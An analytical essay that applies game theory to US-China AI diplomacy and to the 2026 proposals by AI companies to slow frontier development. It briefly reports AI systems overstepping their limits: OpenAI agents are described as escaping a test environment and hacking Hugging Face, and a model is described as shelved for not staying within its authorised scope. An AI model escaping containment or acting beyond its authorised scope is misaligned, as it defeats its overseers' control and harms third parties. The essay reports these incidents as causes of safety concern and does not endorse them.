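The Shenzhen meeting lasted an hour and produced little written agreement on AI. China's summary called for coordination on safety and did not mention chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two sides agreed only "in principle" to explore a way of notifying each other of serious incidents, and that the scope of any such system remained unclear. This is weaker than what Bessent described nine days earlier. Reports from the summit mention no separate session of AI officials, so the exchange due by November seems to have consisted mainly of the leaders'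 conversation.

The main result emerged the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Bessent first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", which is a much narrower promise. In September the Pentagon had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them act faster than their enemies.

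Trump announced "joint guardrails" on the same day, and added that "whoever wins SI wins".

### Spiral or real conflict?

The two countries have gone through something close to a defection spiral over chips. American controls gave China more reason to build its own industry, and China's low demand for American chips then looked to Washington like a decision to become self-sufficient. As China depends less on American chips, Washington has less to offer it in return for restraint. Chinese companies used foreign data centres partly to get around the controls, which led to more controls.

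But much of the hostility comes from a conflict of aims that both sides understand. The United States wants to stay ahead, and China does not want to depend on it. Better information would not remove that conflict, just as it would not have reconciled the United States and Japan in the 1930s. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said openly in May that it would be "dumb" to sell the best technology to a country that could copy it and leap ahead.

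Not every unfriendly act has led to a worse one. The leaders met three times in 2026 and extended a trade truce to 10 January 2027. American media reported that Trump had put off tougher chip limits before going to Shenzhen, and he told reporters, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there." He knew how the controls would look in Beijing, which puts him at the second hypergame level on this point. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told The Straits Times that strategic competition could not easily change, but that both sides could stop domestic politics from taking over the relationship.

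Beijing's most important belief is about whether the United States would race even if China stopped. Chinese officials who think it would have some evidence. Trump's complaint that a slowdown would let China get ahead is consistent with a stag hunt, because it assumes that China keeps going. But after Shenzhen he also said he was open to reasonable regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". That objection does not fit a stag hunt, because it would still apply if China paused. However, he was talking about regulation in general, and a government worried about trillions of dollars might accept a limited slowdown of the most dangerous work. It remains untested whether either country would hold back if the other paused.

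### What each measure could correct

| Measure | Position in late November 2026 | Mistake it could correct |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Agreement in principle, with no public definition of an incident | An accident that looks like an attack |
| Exchange of testing practice | An American expectation, with no published result | A wrong estimate of how dangerous the models are |
| Human control of military decisions | An unwritten understanding that Bessent described | Fear that the rival will let machines start a war, if either side can check |
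| Licensed sales of H200 chips | American approval, few Chinese orders | Very little, since a rival seeking supremacy might also sell second-tier chips |

The incident channel addresses the problem that Acemoglu and Wolitzky thought most important, which is that one side can misread the other without the other knowing. Suppose AI agents break into a Chinese power company's network, and Beijing puts the chance that Washington ordered it at 40 percent. If Beijing complains and Washington denies it, Beijing learns almost nothing, because Washington would also deny an attack it had ordered.

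A warning that arrives before the victim has noticed is much better evidence of innocence. If an innocent Washington would send such a warning half the time and a guilty one 2 percent of the time, receiving it lowers the estimated probability of guilt from 40 to about 3 percent. But once the channel exists, the absence of a warning raises the estimate from 40 to 57 percent.

Washington might say nothing after an accident because the American company had not told its own government, or because the two sides had different ideas of what to report. Unless Beijing considered these possibilities, a vaguely defined channel could increase its suspicion. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Settling these details would be more useful than another summit.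 Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University similarly thinks the leaders' agreements should be judged by whether they become working arrangements.

Unlike the channel, exchanging test methods could bring the two governments' estimates of c together by giving them shared evidence about how models behave. That could move one government from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt. But they would have to share results as well as methods, and a laboratory's alarming results also reveal what its models can do.

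None of these measures gives much evidence about whether the rival would exploit restraint. To show that it would not, a government has to offer the kind of reassurance Kydd described, which an aggressor would refuse to give. The chip issue, which the Fudan scholars call the most "readily verifiable test" of sincerity, is easy to verify but is a poor test of preferences. Giving up the controls would lower the US payoff under mutual restraint by 16 points whether Washington puts c at 10 or at 30, so a frightened American government would refuse as readily as an aggressive one. Trump has suggested selling China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they will no longer be the most advanced, but this would prove little because an aggressor could accept that loss too.

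A visible slowdown is more revealing, though not immediately. With equal chips, the United States loses 16 points at either value of c if it holds back for a round while China accelerates, so an aggressor could slow down as a pretence and lose no more than a peaceable government would. If China then slows down too, a government that puts c at 10 gains 6 points by accelerating again, while one that puts it at 30 loses 14. Beijing would therefore learn most from what Washington did after both had slowed down, and Washington would learn most about Beijing in the same way. Neither government had offered such a slowdown by the end of the Shenzhen summit.

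## Rival AI companies and the 2026 proposals to slow down

The leading AI companies have said a good deal about what they would do if their competitors stopped racing, while the American and Chinese governments have said little about how they would respond to each other stopping. The companies' statements come close to published payoffs, but they come from businesses that want customers, investors and favourable laws.

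### Google as a reason to build

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk about starting an AI laboratory. He wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". He and Musk founded OpenAI with others that December. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against the company.

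Altman's argument did not depend on what Google wanted. If nobody can stop AI, mutual restraint is impossible and all that remains to be settled is who comes first. The British railway memorandum of 1903 had also left mutual restraint out of its comparison, though Altman considered it before dismissing it. Acting on this belief helped make it true. OpenAI gave Google a new competitor, and in 2021 a group that included Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, left to found another, Anthropic.

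### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the policy set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each level required, and committed the company to pausing if it could not meet them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

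Anthropic's reason was that the danger depends on what every developer does. It argued that if one company paused while others went ahead with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Firstpost reports that its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

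The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors' actions from a more demanding list of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. In an appendix, Anthropic promises to stay in line with those recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. The July revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

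Taken at face value, these are stag hunt preferences: Anthropic would hold back if the others did, but not otherwise. It also claims that pausing alone would be worse for the world as well as for Anthropic, because its absence would increase the danger. This goes further than RAND's model, in which a country that holds back alone suffers the same catastrophe cost as one that races.

The February change is the clearest case of a company revising its declared policy because of what it believed about its rivals. Anthropic was predicting that they would race ahead if it paused, which it had not yet done.

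A conditional pledge can encourage more restraint than an unconditional one. As in the earlier examples, a rival with prisoner's dilemma preferences will race if Anthropic pauses unconditionally, but has reason to hold back if Anthropic would notice its cheating and match it. This works only if the rival knows what would satisfy Anthropic and believes that Anthropic would then keep its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz treats the change as a matter of trust, because Anthropic had gone back on earlier commitments. A company that has rewritten one promise under competitive pressure will find it harder to persuade others to rely on its next one.

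### The employees' letter

On 28 July employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The statement soon had more than 1,300 signatures. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signers.

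According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), AI may be safer if everyone slows down, but any company that slows alone risks defeat. Axios calls this "the classic prisoner's dilemma", but the description fits a stag hunt equally well, because it doesn't specify whether a company would still race if all the others had stopped. The signers wrote only that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any one company from slowing alone.

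The letter asked for tools and committed nobody to slow down. OpenAI's statement of support, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, said that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's wording. A company in a prisoner's dilemma could also have supported the letter, just as a government in the same position would sign a treaty.

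### September

The tone of the debate changed that summer because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors and because, in July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused some of its frontier training in August and moved resources to safety. By 11 September Altman had told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, though Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that agreement could be difficult.

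The next day Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives independent evaluators the same sort of access as its employees, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

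Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone. The second depends on competitors and the third on governments.

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind: the speed of recent progress and the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers. Both reasons raise c, the cost of hurrying, but neither is a reason to trust OpenAI or Google more. If anything, Amodei had learned about the danger from a rival's accident, and he urged every company to act as if the accident had been its own.

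Altman replied the same day that he agreed and that OpenAI would also admit evaluators, according to Constantin's *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026). He expected a cost but thought it worthwhile, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). Musk wrote "Dario is right", then added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

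Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and noted that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. His position is coherent if every company fears losing control so much that it would pause whatever the others did, which Roussel and colleagues call Safe Harmony. It would also suit a company that is behind and does not want a slowdown to preserve its rivals' lead.

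On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Zuckerberg signed it two weeks after questioning the need for a slowdown, which suggests that it does little to slow companies down.

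Antitrust law may also bar the companies from agreeing among themselves to slow their work, which is why Amodei wants the government to grant a waiver. Two companies might both want a joint pause but not dare to arrange it, so the lack of one is weaker evidence of the companies' preferences than it looks.

### The proposals of 30 November

Amodei and OpenAI returned to the subject on the same day. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called for a law on frontier AI and listed steps that Anthropic had already taken. The company had paused general releases of new frontier models and moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January for its next model. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* adds that Anthropic used the delay to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, and would extend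 the delay if its safeguards in January were not good enough.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains that the wait is meant to give human researchers time to study a new model before it helps build the next one, and that the authorities could extend it.

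Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control over the future, and asked other developers to make the same commitment. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants developers to show they can monitor a model reliably before building a more powerful one. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common standards, which would let a cautious company keep up with its rivals.

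This is as close as OpenAI has come to stating its payoffs. It held back alone, found that this left it worse off, and would like to hold back again if others join in. A country in the stag hunt would say the same after getting a payoff of 14 when it had hoped for 60. But OpenAI paused after its own security failures and would have had reason to stop even with no competitors, so the pause was not a test of its rivals.

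### Steps that did not wait for rivals

| Step | Depends on what rivals do? | Another reason to take it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses training in August and September | No | Its agents had broken out of their restrictions |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | No | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | No | Better protection against theft of its model |
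| Anthropic waits 14 days before using new models in research | No | Time to find faults before building on them |
| Anthropic admits embedded evaluators | No | Credit with customers and regulators |
| OpenAI admits embedded evaluators | Announced in reply to Anthropic | The same |
| Anthropic follows its industry-wide recommendations | Yes | |
| Companies agree on a limit to the rate of progress | Yes, and on government permission | |

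Reuters reported the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October.

The unconditional steps are better evidence than the promises, but they mainly show that the companies fear accidents and theft. Even a company that wanted to win above all else would not want a rival to steal its model, or its own agents to attack another firm. Suppose an observer gives even odds that Anthropic has stag hunt preferences, and thinks a company with those preferences would delay its next model 60 percent of the time. If a company with prisoner's dilemma preferences would delay 10 percent of the time, news of a delay raises the observer's estimate to 86 percent. If that company would delay 40 percent of the time to protect its own secrets, the estimate rises only to 60 percent.

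The size of the sacrifice is also in dispute. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay, reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who wants companies to stop altogether, is unimpressed by the 14-day wait. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he imagines six more generations of Anthropic's model Claude arriving once self-improvement takes off, in which case the waits would add up to 12 weeks.

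Plous recommended initiatives with a clear time limit, and Anthropic's delay roughly fits that description. But a rival needs time to notice and respond, and six weeks is short for an industry that plans its largest training runs months ahead. By Freedom Bunker's count, Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Google had presumably trained those models earlier, and Anthropic also released new models on 9 November, so the releases do not show that Google rejected restraint.

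### Talk and commercial motives

A company that thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma has good reason to talk as if it were in a stag hunt. In the earlier example, a company that puts c at 10 gets 50 if everyone races, but 66 if its talk of restraint persuades its rival to slow down while it keeps racing. A company that puts c at 30 gains even more from persuading its rival, because both can then hold back and it gets 60 instead of 30. Both kinds of company therefore have reason to call for restraint.

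Outsiders have also noticed the timing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to go public. He asks why anyone should let the industry police itself, even if Amodei's concern is genuine. *Same Song, New Ticker*, in the critical newsletter Tech Trenches, notes that Anthropic went public on 19 November and announced the delay 11 days later. Its shares rose about 7 percent on the morning of the announcement, though index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

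An offer can be sincere even if its motive is commercial. If Anthropic is ahead, it has a selfish reason both to propose an agreement and to keep it, like the frontrunner in Roussel and colleagues' model. Its rivals should then worry less about cheating than about terms that favour the leader, such as rules that only a large company can afford to follow.

Private statements would be better evidence than essays, and one has become public. In October Politico reported on a draft bill that Anthropic had been presenting to Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have overridden some state rules. In his November essay Amodei asked for much broader powers and wanted states to be free to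 go further. Anthropic may have changed its mind in six weeks, or it may have asked lawmakers for what it thought they would pass. Either way, the draft is a reason not to infer a company's preferences from its chief executive's essays alone.

### What anyone has verified

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, worked inside Anthropic and reported in November that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also found that Anthropic's own use of AI probably caused around 80 percent of the speed-up. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The best outside measurement therefore shows Anthropic accelerating during the months when Amodei called for a slower pace. A company with either payoff order would accelerate as long as it expected its rivals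 to continue.

Nobody outside Anthropic saw its original schedule, so outsiders have only the company's word that there was a delay. Its share prospectus of 26 October mentioned a delay of more than a month. Tech Trenches, though sceptical, believes that some part of the schedule changed, since a false statement in the prospectus would carry legal risk. Tech Trenches also finds no evidence in Amodei's essay that anyone is checking the 14-day wait.

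OpenAI's steps are no easier to check. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* says it is unclear whether the September pause has ended. OpenAI wants to base its first threshold partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Pachocki accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture the gains from letting a model reason at length. OpenAI's supporting data come from its own code, which outsiders cannot examine. Altman and Brockman did not propose a body to enforce the limits.

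Embedded evaluators could help because they would see each company's moves and its rivals might believe their reports. If Anthropic delayed a model and METR confirmed it, OpenAI would not have to guess whether the delay was real. To confirm a delay, the evaluators would need permission to report on training schedules as well as safety practices.

### Which game each company sees

| Company | Game it claims to be in | What it seems to expect of rivals | Deeds |
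|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Stag hunt | In February, that they would race ahead; in autumn, that example and law could bring them along | Delayed a model, admitted evaluators, kept improving quickly |
| OpenAI | Stag hunt | That they will gain ground if it pauses alone | Paused after accidents, promised to admit evaluators |
| Google DeepMind | Probably a stag hunt, from Hassabis's support | Unclear | Continued to release models |
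| xAI | Stag hunt, from Musk's brief agreement | That research will continue whatever anyone says | Signed the accord |
| Meta | One in which each company's own caution is enough | That they need no agreement | Delayed a model alone, signed the accord |

The rows for Google, xAI and Meta are tentative because their leaders said little. OpenAI's row omits a tension in its plans. Nine days after Altman's pledge, OpenAI published *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which listed an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals while calling for shared standards on self-improvement.

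If Anthropic and OpenAI both mean what they say, their race results partly from mutual false suspicion, and each could gain by believing the other. By 30 November each had told the other so in public, and they were still competing. This may be because neither believes the other's claims, or because a company has to trust more than one rival. Suppose a company would hold back if it were at least 53 percent sure that everyone else would, as in the earlier example with c at 30. If it has four rivals and gives each an independent 80 percent chance of holding back, the chance that all four will is only 41 percent. It would need to be about 85 percent sure of each. A company could therefore think each rival is probably sincere and still race.

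Amodei proposes changing rivals' payoffs instead of waiting to trust them, which he calls a "race to the top". He writes that when job candidates tell other companies they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, those companies soon become more interested in it. Altman's quick pledge on evaluators is consistent with this, though it may have been mostly for good publicity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company that leads to set an example also induces others to race towards superintelligence.

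No step in 2026 clearly shows a company slowing down because it had come to trust a rival more. Anthropic's February change went the other way. OpenAI's pledge on evaluators copied a rival's move but didn't show any new belief about Anthropic's aims. The companies attributed their pauses and delays to accidents, security and the speed of progress.

### China in the companies' reasoning

Amodei treats China differently from his American competitors. He writes that stopping AI development is undesirable partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". If he believes that losing to OpenAI would be disappointing but losing to China would be disastrous, Anthropic can be in a stag hunt with OpenAI and close to a prisoner's dilemma with China. He still wants Washington to seek an agreement with Beijing, so he does not treat cooperation with China as hopeless.

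China also limits how far American companies could slow down together. Amodei hopes that slower progress would give "an extra year or two" for safety work, but he also says that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If China kept its pace, a one-year delay would erase even a 12-month lead, and a two-year delay would put China well ahead. The plan therefore requires that China agree to slow down or that something else slow China.

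Amodei would hold China back with export controls on chips and measures against distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. These restrictions make an American slowdown safer for the United States and, as the previous section explained, more threatening to Beijing. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has other ways to restrain China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Neither of them needs to believe that China is racing to AGI, because a Chinese industry that only followed close behind would also use up the American lead.

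The same fear can excuse a company from slowing down at all. If it expects Chinese competitors to continue, an American company can say that it wants mutual restraint and never have to practise it. OpenAI's 2015 argument about Google worked the same way. Amodei sets one condition that does not depend on any rival, writing that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In January, Anthropic must judge whether its safeguards are good enough to begin training, and its competitors will probably still be moving ahead.
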